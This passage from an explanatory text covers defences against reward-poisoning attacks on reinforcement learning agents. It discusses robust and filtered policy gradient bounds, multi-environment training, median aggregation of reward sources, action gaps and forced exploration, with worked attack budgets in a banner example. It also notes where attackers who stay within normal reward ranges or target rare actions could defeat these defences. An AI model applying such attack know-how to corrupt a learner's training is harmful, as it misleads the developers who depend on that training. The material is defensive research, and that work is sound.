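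The method needs training tasks that resemble the real one and someone who knows the right actions in them. When the researchers replaced 30% of the correct actions with the second-best one, the transformer's loss doubled from 13 to 26 in bandit tests without an attack. They suggest that the transformer does well partly because it learns what tasks normally look like and can discount implausible rewards. The attacker in these tests could go far outside the normal range, so an attacker who stays within it might be harder to resist. The researchers also chose the corrupted steps at random, which left about 60% of each action's rewards uncorrupted, so the tests don't show whether the defence can protect a rare action.

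### Defences for deep agents

The best theoretical evidence for gradient-based learners comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*. Their attacker can take over a fraction ε of all episodes and change any reward or next state within them, after seeing what the agent does. They proved that for any learner there is a task in which it has at least a one in four chance of ending up with a policy worse than the best by

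ε / (2(1 − γ))

or more, even with unlimited data. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and the attacker controls 1% of episodes, this is 0.5 out of a possible 100.

They found that natural policy gradient, an existing method, already has some protection. If corrupted rewards have a fixed limit, its final policy falls short of the best by at most the order of √ε, where ε is the fraction of episodes corrupted. For unlimited rewards, they designed filtered policy gradient, which screens out suspicious data and has a shortfall of the order of ε^(1/4). If 1% of episodes are corrupted, √ε is 0.1 and ε^(1/4) is about 0.32, before multiplying by factors that depend on the task. Natural policy gradient therefore has the better guarantee when corrupted rewards stay within a fixed limit. This fits the grid tests, where it lost little reward under attack.

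The guarantees cover an attacker who concentrates on episodes in which the agent takes a rare action, but only by allowing a larger loss. In the banner example, corrupting about 5% of steps kept the learner on the wrong banner, and it lost almost 0.2 per step. The square root of 0.05 is 0.22, so that loss would be consistent with a guarantee of order √ε.

The proofs assume that Q-values are weighted sums of known features, which is not true of a neural network trained from scratch. Zhang, Chen and colleagues built a neural-network version of the filter and report that it learned well on simulated robot-control tasks despite corruption. The filter doesn't need ε as an input, and they say it learns as effectively as standard methods when there is no corruption.

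Developers can also train an agent in several randomly chosen environments and average the rewards across them, as Bouhaddi and Adi propose in *Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They offer theoretical guarantees but leave comparisons with other defences to future work.

Using several reward sources could help with rare actions if the sources are independent. Suppose ten sources each report a reward for the same action and an attacker controls one of them. Even by corrupting every report from that source, an in-range attacker can move the average by at most a tenth of R. If the honest sources agree exactly, taking the median of all ten reports removes the error. The developer has to pay for the extra sources, and the defence fails if one supplier provides them all.

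### Larger gaps and more exploration

Designers can also widen the action gap, but this helps against an in-range attacker only if the gap grows relative to the reward range, R. In a one-step choice, the gap condition holds if the attacker alters less than gap/(2R) of each action's samples. Suppose good and bad actions differ by 0.2 on average, but every reward also includes a random bonus of up to 9 that doesn't depend on the action, so R is 10. The limit is then 1% of each action's samples. If the designer removes the bonus, R falls to 1 and the limit rises to 10%. Removing it does no harm on clean data and speeds up learning by reducing noise.

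Widening the gap itself is rarely so easy. The standard form of reward shaping, which never changes the best policy, leaves the gap unchanged because it shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, as it did in the two-state task. A designer could widen the gap by giving the maximum reward for every correct action and the minimum for every other, but a designer who knew the correct action in every state would hardly need reinforcement learning. Any mistake about which action is correct would also teach the agent the wrong behaviour, even without an attack.

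A larger gap doesn't help once all the rewards for an action are false. To prevent that, the learner can keep trying every action often enough that the attacker can't corrupt most of any action's samples. Suppose the attacker can alter 5% of all steps in the banner task, where the average reward is 0.8 for red and 0.6 for blue. If the learner shows each banner on more than 25% of steps, the attacker can alter less than 20% of either banner's samples. Each alteration changes a reward by at most 1, so the difference between the averages shifts by less than 0.2, and red still has the higher average at the end of training no matter when the attacker acts.

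To show the worse banner on 25% of steps, the learner has to pick at random half the time. Without an attack, this lowers its average reward to 0.75, compared with 0.79 when it picks at random 10% of the time. With more actions, this loss grows quickly and the protection eventually fails. With 100 actions, the learner can't try each one on more than 1% of steps, so an attacker who can alter 5% of steps can falsify every reward for several of them.
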